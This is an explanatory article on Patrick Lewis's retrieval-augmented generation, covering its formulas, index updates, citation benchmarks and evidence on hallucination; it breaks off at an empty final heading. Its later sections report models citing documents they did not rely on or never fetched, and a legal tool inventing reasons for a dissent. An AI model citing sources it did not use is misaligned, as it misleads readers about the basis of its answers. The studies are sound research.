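# Patrick Lewis on grounding as a remedy for hallucination in language models

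## Patrick Lewis and the two places a model can keep knowledge

Patrick Lewis is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. He is the lead author of *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), written with Ethan Perez and ten other researchers. The paper introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents relevant to a query and a language model uses them to write its answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on a very large body of text and produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. RAG is based on the view that a model should draw on text people can read and edit, as well as on what it memorised in training. TIME's *Patrick Lewis* (2024) reported that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia had adopted the technique by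 September 2024.

Lewis first played with language models as a chemistry student. He told TIME that he had wanted ever since to find ways for computers to help people understand and use knowledge. He took his doctorate at University College London and Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta. Underline's *Patrick Lewis*, a conference speaker's biography, names Sebastian Riedel and Pontus Stenetorp as his supervisors. He stayed at Meta as a research scientist and in 2022 joined Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. In September 2024 he was its director of machine learning. *Command A*, Cohere's April 2025 report on one of its models, lists him as an author, along with Aleksandra Piktus, who also co-wrote the RAG paper.

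### Parametric and non-parametric memory

Training adjusts a model's weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Any fact the model can reproduce unaided comes from these numbers, which Lewis and colleagues call its parametric memory. The weights don't store facts as readable sentences, so an editor can't find "Lima is the capital of Peru" in them to check or correct it. Non-parametric memory is text outside the model, in an index that a program can search and a person can change. Facebook AI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020), a blog post that Lewis signed with Riedel, Piktus and Douwe Kiela, describes the same distinction in exam terms, with a model working closed-book if it has only its weights and open-book if it can also retrieve text.

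The RAG paper begins from three faults in purely parametric models. They cannot easily expand or revise their memory, cannot readily show what a prediction is based on, and may hallucinate.

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, though writers define it differently. Merritt (2023), in *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*, an article for the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a hallucination as a plausible but incorrect answer. When Lewis and colleagues asked people to judge their system's factuality, they defined factuality as whether trusted external sources could corroborate a statement. A true statement that no source supports is therefore not a hallucination by Merritt's definition, but it would fail Lewis and colleagues' test of factuality. Grounding, the proposed remedy, means making a model's answer depend on text supplied to it as well as on what it memorised.

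The remedy fits the three faults unevenly. The paper claims that models with both kinds of memory can address "some of these issues" because people can revise the stored knowledge directly and inspect what the model retrieved. Direct access solves the problem of revision. Inspection partly shows where an answer came from, since a reader can see which passages the model had. But neither provides a mechanism against hallucination. A model may have a correct passage in its input and still write something false, so whether grounding reduces hallucination has to be tested by experiment.

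### From knowledge in the weights to an index in the middle

The idea grew out of work on how much knowledge a model's weights could hold. According to the publication list in dblp's *Patrick S. H. Lewis*, Lewis and six others published *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* in 2019. Four of the seven later co-wrote the RAG paper. The 2019 study treated a pretrained model as a database and tested it with sentences that had a word missing. The RAG paper takes it as established that such models learn a good deal of factual knowledge without any external memory. In 2020 most of the same group published *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, which studied the effect of giving the model relevant text.

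Merritt, who interviewed Lewis, reports that the London team had been looking for ways to pack more knowledge into a model's parameters and was measuring its progress on its own benchmark. The group drew on earlier methods and on a paper from Google researchers. Lewis recalled that the team wanted "a trained system that had a retrieval index in the middle of it", one that could learn to generate any text. When he plugged in a promising retrieval system from another team at the company, the first results were so good that his supervisor told him to "take the win". Lewis said the team had always meant to find a nicer name, but "no one had a better idea" when the time came to write the paper.

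Lewis and colleagues name two recent systems, REALM and ORQA, that already joined a language model to a trainable retriever. Both had been tested only on extractive question answering, where the system copies its answer from a document. In the RAG paper, Lewis and colleagues joined retrieval to a model that writes freely, so the same design could answer questions, write them or check claims.

### How the 2020 system worked

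The non-parametric memory was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Lewis and colleagues cut every article into 100-word passages, 21 million in all. A neural network, the document encoder, turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The vectors went into an index built for fast approximate search.

The retriever was Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), another Facebook system, and dblp lists Lewis among its authors too. It has a second network, the query encoder, that turns the user's input into a vector of the same kind. To score a passage, the system takes the inner product of the two vectors: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher score means a better match. The scores then become probabilities:

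$$p_\eta(z|x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is a passage, $q(x)$ and $d(z)$ are their vectors, and $\eta$ is the set of retriever weights. The exponential makes every score positive, and $\propto$ means that the system rescales the results to sum to one. The system keeps only the $k$ best passages, five or ten during training. Facebook AI suggests that for the question "When did the first mammal appear on Earth?", these might come from the articles on mammals, the history of the Earth and the evolution of mammals.

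The generator was BART-large, a pretrained model with 400 million parameters that reads one text and writes another. It received the input joined end to end with one retrieved passage at a time, so five passages gave five sets of predictions, which the system then combined.

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole answer:

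$$p_{\text{RAG-Sequence}}(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

The output $y$ has $N$ tokens, where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $y_{1:i-1}$ is all the tokens before it. The generator, with weights $\theta$, assigns the next token the probability $p_\theta(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$, given the input $x$, the passage $z$ and the tokens so far. The product $\prod$ multiplies these probabilities into a probability for the full answer given one passage. The sum $\sum$ adds the results over the top $k$ passages, each weighted by its retrieval probability. The formula is an approximation because it leaves out the rest of the 21 million passages.

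An invented example shows what the weighting does. Suppose the retriever returns two passages, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The generator gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when it uses the first passage and 0.1 when it uses the second, which is off the point. The right answer's total probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the retriever instead gives the passages probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the generator stays the same, the total falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The useful passage is still there, but the right answer has gone from likely to unlikely because the retriever ranked the passages badly.

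RAG-Token does the sum and the product in the opposite order:

$$p_{\text{RAG-Token}}(y|x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

The symbols are the same, but the system now averages over the passages at every token, so different parts of an answer can draw on different passages. The two formulas agree for a one-token answer but differ when an answer needs two facts from different passages. In another invented example, two passages are equally probable and the answer has two tokens. One passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Under RAG-Sequence, each passage gives the full answer a probability of 0.09, so the average is also 0.09. Under RAG-Token, each token has an average probability of 0.5, so the full answer has a probability of 0.25.

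Something like this happened when Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write a clue for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with "Hemingway" as the answer. One retrieved passage dominated as the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*, but after the first token of each title no passage stood out. The researchers suspected that BART had the titles stored in its weights, so they gave it the words "The Sun" without any retrieval, and it completed the title. The retrieved text had served as a cue, and parametric memory had supplied the rest. Parametric memory probably also explains why RAG correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

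### Training the two parts together

Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, without labels for which passage it should have fetched. Each step changed the weights to raise the probability of the correct output (in the paper's terms, to minimise its negative logarithm). Since the formula includes the retriever's probabilities, this trains the retriever along with the generator. In the first worked example, the good passage contributes 0.56 of the total 0.59, about 95 percent, while the retriever gave it only 70 percent of the weight. A training step narrows that gap by moving the query's vector closer to the useful passage's vector.

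The researchers trained only the query encoder and BART, which the paper calls "end-to-end" training. They kept the document encoder and the index fixed, because any change to the encoder would have put the stored vectors of all 21 million passages out of date and forced them to rebuild the index repeatedly. REALM does this during its pretraining, but the researchers found they could do without this step. Their retriever started from DPR, which had already learned from labelled examples which passages answer which questions.

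With joint training, RAG-Sequence exactly matched the reference answer on 44.0 percent of development questions from Natural Questions. The figure was 41.2 percent with the retriever frozen in its initial state and 31.8 percent with BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Most of the advantage over BM25 therefore came from the pretrained retriever, and joint training added nearly three points. On FEVER, a test of whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, BM25 did slightly better than dense retrieval. The researchers thought this might be because FEVER claims contain many names, which word matching finds easily.

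### What the name covers now

Most later systems called RAG skip the joint training. They put the retrieved text into a prompt, the text a language model receives as input, and leave both parts unchanged. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation*, describes RAG as making a language model fetch documents before it answers. In Cohere's documentation, which uses a model from May 2026, a developer sends the documents along with the user's message, and the model bases its response on them. *Beyond Naive RAG*, hamel.dev's notes on a talk, points out that the name "stuck" even though the 2020 paper described something quite different from the term's common meaning.

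The prompt-based design lets a developer pair almost any search tool with almost any model, including one whose weights the developer can't access, and swap the documents or ask for citations without changing either. But it loses two features of the original system. The passages usually go into the prompt together, so the model doesn't weight the predictions from each one by its retrieval probability. The retriever also doesn't learn from wrong answers, so it will repeat a mistake on the next query unless somebody notices and fixes it. The 2020 experiments measured a small, jointly trained system, so they are better evidence for the general idea of two memories than for any particular product now sold under the same name.

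Some recent work has brought training back in another form. According to *What is Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, *ReSearch* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach models to alternate between searching and reasoning. The model learns to use a search tool while working out an answer, whereas the 2020 system retrieved passages using only the input.

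## Updating a model's knowledge and checking its sources

Keeping knowledge as text outside the model should bring three benefits, and each needs its own evidence. Updatability means that people can change the system's answers by changing the text, which works only if the generator follows the new text even where its weights contain an older fact. Attribution means linking a claim in the output to the source said to support it, so the system must find the right source as well as the right answer. Verifiability means that a reader can confirm the claim from that source. This requires a source that the reader can open and that supports the claim, and someone has to check it.

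### Swapping the index

Lewis and colleagues called RAG's memory "human-readable" and "human-writable". An editor can change a document and run the new passages through the document encoder without changing any weights.

To test this, the researchers built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between then and December 2018, the date of the main index. They then asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", using each index in turn.

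| Index in use | Answers naming the 2016 leader | Answers naming the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Only the index differed between the two runs, so it must have caused the change in the answers. This is good evidence that the generator usually follows the text it receives, at least on short factual questions.

Even with the right index, though, about three answers in ten were wrong, and most of these errors were not simply out of date. With the 2018 index, 32 percent of the answers were wrong, but only 12 percent named the 2016 leader. The other 20 percent named neither the 2016 nor the 2018 leader, and newer text won't fix those errors, since the model probably failed to find the right passage or misread it. The 12 percent might have come from BART's weights or from 2018 articles that still mentioned a former leader, and the paper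 doesn't separate the two explanations.

The test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers replaced all the articles at once with versions that Wikipedia's volunteers had already revised over two years. Someone correcting a single fact has to find every passage that repeats it, or the retriever may keep fetching the old version.

The 2020 paper didn't test a model without retrieval on the 82 questions. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) made that comparison on a larger set in *Atlas*, for which Lewis shared first authorship. The retrieval system it describes, also called Atlas, has 11 billion parameters. They collected 806 test questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal, then Everton). They trained Atlas on 248 similar questions with 2017 answers and gave it a 2017 Wikipedia index. They trained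 T5, a model of about the same size without retrieval, on the same questions. Atlas got 57.7 percent of the 2017 answers right and T5 got 12.1 percent.

The researchers then gave Atlas a 2020 index without retraining it. It produced the 2020 answer 53.1 percent of the time and the old one 10.2 percent of the time. When they also trained it on 2020 answers, it produced the 2020 answer 60.5 percent of the time, so the new index alone had achieved most of that accuracy.

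T5 scored only 3.6 percent on the 2020 questions even after training on 2020 answers, probably because its original training text was older. This isn't a fair test of retraining, since 248 questions can't teach a model the answers to 806 others. To update T5 properly, a developer would train it further on a large body of recent text or edit particular facts in its weights. The Atlas experiment included neither. It shows that swapping the index works without retraining, but not how close a well-funded retraining would come to the same result.

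An index can require a lot of memory. Atlas's Wikipedia index took up 49 GB on graphics processors, and a version that added a large collection of web pages took up 587 GB. Compression cut these to about 4 GB and 50 GB with little loss of accuracy.

People can also delete text from an index. Izacard and colleagues did this when they suspected that the web pages in their index contained some of the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams on 57 subjects. They estimated that 2.8 percent of the questions had leaked, removed the suspect passages and ran the test again. The score fell from 56.4 to 55.8 percent.

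An older index sometimes gives better results than a newer one. On Natural Questions, Atlas scored 64.0 percent with Wikipedia from December 2018 but 59.6 percent with Wikipedia from December 2021. People had typed those questions into Google within a short period, and the expected answers date from then. For example, a system asked when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham must answer 2018 to score, although Ireland won there again in 2022. Swapping the index removes older text that a question about the past may need. *It's About Time* (2024) addresses this problem with TempRALM, a proposed retrieval system that can use an index holding several versions of a document and needs no retraining.

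### An answer together with its evidence

TIME reported in 2024 that Lewis had been building systems at Cohere that cite their external sources, so that people can check the output more easily. He told the magazine he hoped the entire world could one day come with "footnotes that you can investigate if you want."

A system can get a claim right but its source wrong. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that Lewis co-wrote, measures how often this happens. It combines eleven datasets of questions, claims and conversations, all based on one copy of Wikipedia from August 2019, and lists the pages that contain the evidence for each correct output.

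The benchmark first checks the retrieved pages with a measure called R-precision, which is $r/R$. Here $R$ is the number of pages in the evidence set, and $r$ is the number of those pages among the system's top $R$ results. If a question needs two pages and the system ranks one of them first and an irrelevant page second, R-precision is 1/2. An answer earns credit only when R-precision is 1:

$$\text{KILT score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, e_i$$

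There are $n$ questions, $a_i$ is the ordinary score for answer $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 if a complete set of evidence pages came out on top and 0 if it didn't. A right answer with the wrong page therefore counts for nothing. The 2020 RAG system lost a good deal under this rule:

| Dataset | Answer alone | Answer with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 86.31 | 53.45 |
| Natural Questions | 44.39 | 32.69 |
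| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 71.27 | 38.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two pages) | 26.97 | 3.21 |

On Natural Questions, about a quarter of the correct answers came without the right page ranked first. The share was nearly half on TriviaQA and almost nine in ten on HotpotQA.

These figures may be too harsh, because Wikipedia repeats itself and a page outside the recorded set may contain the same fact. Petroni and colleagues paid annotators to look for more evidence, which raised the average for Natural Questions from 1 page to 1.57. The rule is lenient in other ways, since it accepts a whole page where a reader would want the sentence, and credits the right page even if a separate program supplied it after the answer was written. A high KILT score would therefore show that good evidence accompanied the answers, but not that the answers came from it.

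Izacard and colleagues read the passages that Atlas retrieved for 50 MMLU questions it had answered correctly. In 26 percent of cases, a passage stated everything needed to answer the question, and in 44 percent the passages gave at least some useful background. In 28 percent, they contained nothing that obviously made the question easier, so citing them would not have helped a reader check the answer.

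### Testing Wikipedia's footnotes

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Lewis was one of thirteen researchers who built SIDE, a system that finds such citations in Wikipedia and suggests better ones. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes its two components. A retrieval engine turns the Wikipedia sentence and its context into search queries and looks for evidence in 134 million web pages. A verification engine then scores how well each passage supports the claim, and a document gets the score of its best passage. If a retrieved page outscores the existing citation, SIDE recommends the page.

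The researchers had few examples of bad citations to learn from, so they trained the verification engine to rank Wikipedia's existing sources above the pages their own search had found. Some of those existing sources were poor, but on average they were good enough to train on. To test the engine, the researchers mixed citations that editors had marked as failing verification with citations from Wikipedia's best articles. When they set the threshold to catch 15 percent of the failures, about 90 percent of the citations it flagged were real failures. At this threshold, the engine misses most bad citations, but it gives editors a short list with few good citations to check needlessly.

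For the main test, the researchers chose 2,016 claims for which SIDE scored its own suggestion above the existing citation. Five crowd workers judged the two sources for each claim without knowing which was which. According to the abstract, the workers preferred SIDE's alternative 70 percent of the time for the tenth of citations it rated least likely to support their claims. The introduction gives a figure above 80 percent for citations with very low scores. Both figures are uncertain because the workers seldom agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.2 on which source was better and 0.11 on whether the Wikipedia source contained the evidence.

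The crowd also missed evidence. The researchers examined 136 citations in which the crowd had found no support. Of these, 41.3 percent had none, 30.2 percent contained full evidence in one or more passages, and 7.1 percent had evidence in a form the crawler hadn't captured, such as video.

In a smaller trial, 43 Wikipedia users made 106 judgements, choosing SIDE's source 26 percent of the time and the existing one 16 percent of the time. The trial used claims that SIDE had already flagged as suspect, so these figures don't describe Wikipedia as a whole. They do show that a machine can direct human checkers to weak footnotes, but often can't find a good replacement. Scientific American covered the study when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in October 2023.

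SIDE handled only English text and web pages, and it assumed that the claims were true, so a false sentence would pass if its source repeated the falsehood. The RAG paper similarly acknowledges that neither Wikipedia, which its model uses as memory, nor any other source is likely ever to be entirely factual.

### Whether readers open the footnotes

Lewis left it to readers to investigate the sources "if you want". Most of the time people don't, but the footnotes still affect them.

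Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 people representative of the US adult population. Some saw no references, some saw valid ones, and some saw broken or invented ones. References raised trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, so they encouraged some checking, but too little for people to tell good references from bad.

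In a smaller experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate its replies, which came with no citations, one or five (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*). Some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random links produced less trust than relevant ones, unlike in Li and Aral's study, perhaps because a link about somebody else's question is easy to spot.

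Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.77 percent, and "checking" meant only holding the mouse over a number to see the address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Doubtful people may check more, or checking may create doubt, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which. But when participants checked random links, they trusted those answers no more than answers without citations, so random links seem to have raised trust only when people didn't check them.

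Later studies also found that people rarely check sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on no more than about 12 percent of any chatbot's references, yet their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a firm conclusion, but *Seeing to Think?* (2026) also found less than one click per round to a source's full text, however the interface laid out the sources. Professionals may not be much more careful. In a survey of 30 peer reviewers, *GhostCite* (2026) found that 76.7 percent did not thoroughly check the references in papers they reviewed.

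Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong half the time, left them free to search the web and recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked everything and others trusted the chatbot by default, depending largely on what they already thought of chatbots. This makes footnotes a weaker safeguard, because a wrong answer doesn't reliably prompt people to check more carefully.

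Readers who skip the sources can't treat the presence of citations as a sign of quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no significant link between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8 percent and an accuracy of 85.0 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro had a citation rate of 84.7 percent and an accuracy of 93.7 percent. A comparison of six models could easily miss a modest correlation, but a reader who chose between these two by citation rate would have picked the less accurate one.

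A system may also cite pages it has not read. The links usually come from a real search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced at most about 5 percent of cited addresses to a model's memory. But *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had fetched no more than 2.3 percent of the pages it cited, and otherwise relied on search results.

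Some evidence, however, suggests that citations may help readers spot errors. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), each citation linked a claim about a dataset to the analysis behind it. When the chatbot made occasional mistakes, people appeared to rate its incorrect claims as less accurate if those claims had citations than if they had program code or no explanation. These citations are narrower than a link to a web page, so a reader has much less to search through. If the result holds up elsewhere, pointing Lewis's footnotes to the exact passage would help more than adding more footnotes.

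## How far grounding reduces hallucination, and where it fails

A precise footnote is little use if the claim it supports is wrong. Lewis and colleagues wrote that grounding the model in Wikipedia makes it "hallucinate" less, but they didn't claim that it stops hallucination.

They based this claim partly on their own reading of the output. For a *Jeopardy!* clue to the answer "Washington", BART alone wrote, incorrectly, that the state has more counties than any other. RAG wrote that it is the only state named for a president. Asked to define "middle ear", BART placed it between the middle ear and the nose.

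### The Jeopardy evaluation

For a more systematic comparison, the researchers showed people 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues. BART wrote one clue in each pair and RAG-Token wrote the other, after training on the same task. The evaluators saw the two clues in random order, could look up facts online, and judged which was more factual. The researchers included test sentences to check the evaluators and discarded the work of two who did badly.

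| Judgement on factuality | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| RAG better | 42.7% |
| BART better | 7.1% |
| Both good | 11.7% |
| Both poor | 17.7% |
| No majority | 20.8% |

(The paper's text gives 17 percent for "both good", but only the figures in its table, used here, add up to 100.)

When a majority of evaluators picked one clue over the other, they picked RAG's about six times in seven. That is a large advantage, but it doesn't measure how often RAG hallucinates, because the evaluators compared clues rather than counting false ones, and a winning clue could still contain a mistake. RAG's clue was also poor in at least 17.7 percent of pairs.

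The KILT benchmark compares the same two models on more tasks. Petroni and colleagues found that BART answered 21.75 percent of Natural Questions correctly, about half of RAG's score, and 32.39 percent of TriviaQA, less than half of RAG's. But on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, BART scored 20.55 and RAG only 14.05. The ELI5 score measures overlap with a reference answer, so a lower score doesn't prove that RAG wrote more falsehoods. However, RAG's retriever had an R-precision of only 11 percent on ELI5, so the generator had little to ground its explanations in.

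Early support also came from work on chatbots, where retrieval is harder because the query depends on everything said so far. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested several combinations of retrievers and generators. Human evaluators confirmed that the best systems hallucinated substantially less than existing chatbots and could still hold a conversation. The researchers also found that chatbots without retrieval hallucinated whatever their size or training data. This evidence is not fully independent, since Douwe Kiela co-wrote both this paper and the RAG paper.

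### True, supported and used

The *Jeopardy!* evaluators judged whether a clue was true. Evaluating a grounded answer also means checking whether the retrieved text supports it and whether the model used that text, because an answer can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Peru and the retriever returns a passage about Peruvian cooking. The model answers "Lima" from memory. The answer is true, but the passage doesn't support it.

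Suppose an employee asks how much annual leave she gets. The index still holds last year's handbook, which says 20 days, but the company has since raised the allowance to 25. The model answers "20 days" and cites the handbook, so its answer is false even though the source fully supports it.

Finally, even if the retriever does find a passage that names Lima as Peru's capital, and the model cites it, the model might have written "Lima" without the passage. The answer is true and supported either way, so a researcher can't tell whether the model used the passage by comparing the two. The researcher has to change or remove the text and see whether the answer changes, as Lewis and colleagues did when they swapped one Wikipedia index for another.

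Many evaluations measure only support, usually under the name faithfulness. A University of Toronto (2026) lecture tells students that faithfulness does not concern "the veracity of the claims", only whether the model responded from the context it received. A common way to calculate it is to break the answer into separate claims:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

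The answer about annual leave scores a perfect 1 because the handbook supports its only claim. It is still a hallucination by Merritt's definition, but not by a definition that counts only unsupported statements. Two companies could therefore publish very different hallucination rates for the same answers.

The RAG paper warns that sources can be biased as well as wrong, and the problem may be growing. According to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), studies suggest that modern retrievers tend to rank text written by language models above text written by people. A model's mistake can then be published, indexed and retrieved as the source for another model's answer. The survey mentions one proposed defence, a filter that keeps low-quality text out of the index.

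### When the retriever misses

On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the top retrieved document came from a correct article in 71 percent of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90 percent. Lewis and colleagues compared only article titles, so even a correct article may have supplied the wrong passage.

Questions that need several facts make this worse. If a retriever finds each of two articles seven times in ten, and its misses are independent, it finds both only about half the time. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2022), Liu, Lewis and colleagues tested six models on different kinds of unfamiliar question. Models with retrieval coped fairly well with people and places missing from their training questions, but struggled when a question combined familiar elements in a new way. On Natural Questions, even the strongest result for such questions was 13.1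 percent lower than for the test as a whole, and the researchers name "cascading errors from the retrieval component" as one of the main causes of difficulty. Lewis co-wrote these papers, so the limits they describe are the teams' findings and not his personal statements.

Sometimes the index contains nothing useful. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty "null document" for such cases, but it didn't improve the results, so they left it out. They observed that some of the search queries in MS MARCO, another of their test sets, can't be answered from Wikipedia, and that RAG could use its parametric knowledge instead to give "reasonable responses". This may work for well-known facts, but one query they mention asks about the weather in Volcano, California, which the model could only guess.

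The generator can also stop using retrieval. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, the retriever learned to fetch the same documents regardless of the input. The generator then learned to ignore them, and the system performed the same as BART. The researchers suspected that such tasks depend less on facts, or that long outputs give the retriever too weak a training signal.

### Right answers without a source

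RAG was right 11.8 percent of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues count this as a strength, because a system that copies its answers from documents would have scored zero on those questions.

The ability to answer correctly when no retrieved document states the answer is a strength if only the answer matters. But it makes attribution difficult, because the system has no document to cite in support. If the system still cites the retrieved passages, readers who don't check them will assume they contain the answer.

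The same figure means RAG was wrong in the other 88.2 percent of these cases. A system that could recognise all such cases and decline to answer would lose one right answer for every seven or eight wrong ones it avoided. In medicine or law, most users would probably accept that trade.

Some of the right answers may not have come from memory. The paper points out that a document can contain clues to an answer without stating it. But Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021) suggest another explanation in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. They found that 30 percent of the test questions in three popular datasets had near-duplicates in the training data, so RAG may have learned some of the answers from those near-duplicates.

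A citation can mislead even when the passage does contain the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a citation supports a statement from whether it reflects what the model relied on. They call the second property "citation faithfulness", a different use of the word from the one above. A model may produce an answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. They tested for this and found that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful, which is the worst result, not an average.

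How much this matters depends on what the citation is for. A reader who wants to confirm a fact needs only a source that supports it, which a post-rationalised citation can provide. Someone who maintains the index also needs the model to have used the document. Otherwise, correcting the document may not correct the answer, and the benefit of an editable memory is lost.

### Answering without enough evidence

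A retrieved passage can be on the right subject but not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues (2025) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. They used a language model to sort examples by whether the text was sufficient, so they could distinguish retrieval failures from failures to use sufficient text.

The larger models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did very well when the text was sufficient to answer the question. When it wasn't, they often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Smaller models often hallucinated or declined even when the text was sufficient. Better retrieval would therefore help the large models most, while the small ones also need to get better at using the text they are given.

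Retrieved text can even increase wrong answers. Gemma, a small model from Google, answered incorrectly 10.2 percent of the time with no retrieved text and 66.1 percent of the time with text that was insufficient to answer the question. Part of the increase may arise because retrieval tends to fail on harder questions. But retrieved text also seems to make models less likely to respond "I don't know". Grounding may therefore reduce hallucination on average but increase it on questions where retrieval fails.

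To address this, the researchers estimated whether the text was sufficient, combined that estimate with the model's own confidence, and let the system decline to answer if the two together were too low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the models answered by 2 to 10 percent. KILT can't test the ability to decline, because Petroni and colleagues included only questions that its copy of Wikipedia can answer.

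### Grounded systems in use

Legal research is a demanding test because a lawyer needs both a correct statement of the law and a case that supports it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval-based commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal queries. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. This definition is stricter than either of those above because it includes true statements with bad citations.

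The commercial tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of the queries, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval appears to help, but the tools also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. A low hallucination rate also didn't always make a tool useful. Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lowest rates, but it refused or gave an incomplete answer to more than 60 percent of the queries.

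Some of the errors began with a false premise in the user's question. One user asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI supplied reasons for a dissent. A system that searches for those reasons may not retrieve the documents that would correct the user.

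The tests date from 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. People who build these systems still quote the result. The Spanish-language guide *Por qué RAG sigue alucinando (y cómo frenarlo)* (Blanco, October 2026), for example, opens with it.

Results for news are similar. In their Stanford lecture *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lam and Semnani cite a 2025 BBC test that found significant problems in 51 percent of AI answers about the news, and factual errors in 19 percent of the answers that cited BBC content. In the 2026 comparison of news chatbots mentioned earlier, even Gemini 3 Pro failed on about one question in sixteen. The two studies used different questions and standards, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

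Careful design can lower the hallucination rate. Semnani, Lam and two colleagues built WikiChat, a chatbot that checks its draft against Wikipedia, drops the claims it can't support and adds facts it has retrieved. In conversations with people about recent topics, 97.9 percent of its claims were accurate. This result shows what grounding can achieve when a system also verifies each claim, which is much more than placing documents in a prompt. The finding applies only to subjects on which Wikipedia is informative and mostly right.

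Blanco recommends a similar sequence for business systems: retrieve, restrict the model to the retrieved text, verify each claim against its source, and abstain if the check fails. He also cites Contextual Retrieval, an Anthropic method that reduced retrieval failures by up to 67 percent when combined with reranking, a second pass that reorders the search results. The method helps a system find documents it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't correct false documents or keep the model from ignoring good ones.

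One group of researchers at a September 2025 seminar made a similar distinction. According to the seminar's report, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation – The Future of Search?*, they traced uncertainty in RAG to retrieval, the model's reasoning and data quality, and called for better ways to detect it and tell users about it.

Hallucination may no longer be the most common failure in some uses. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports on systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. Even on detailed, well-defined questions, the errors experts found most often were wrong or incomplete answers. Hallucination, which the study counts separately, was less frequent and occurred mainly where the model had to summarise earlier work, reconcile several findings or verify a claim. According to the study, searching more papers won't fix failures of reasoning. If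 a question depends on how two studies fit together, the retriever may find both and the model may still draw the wrong conclusion.

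## Long context windows and retrieval

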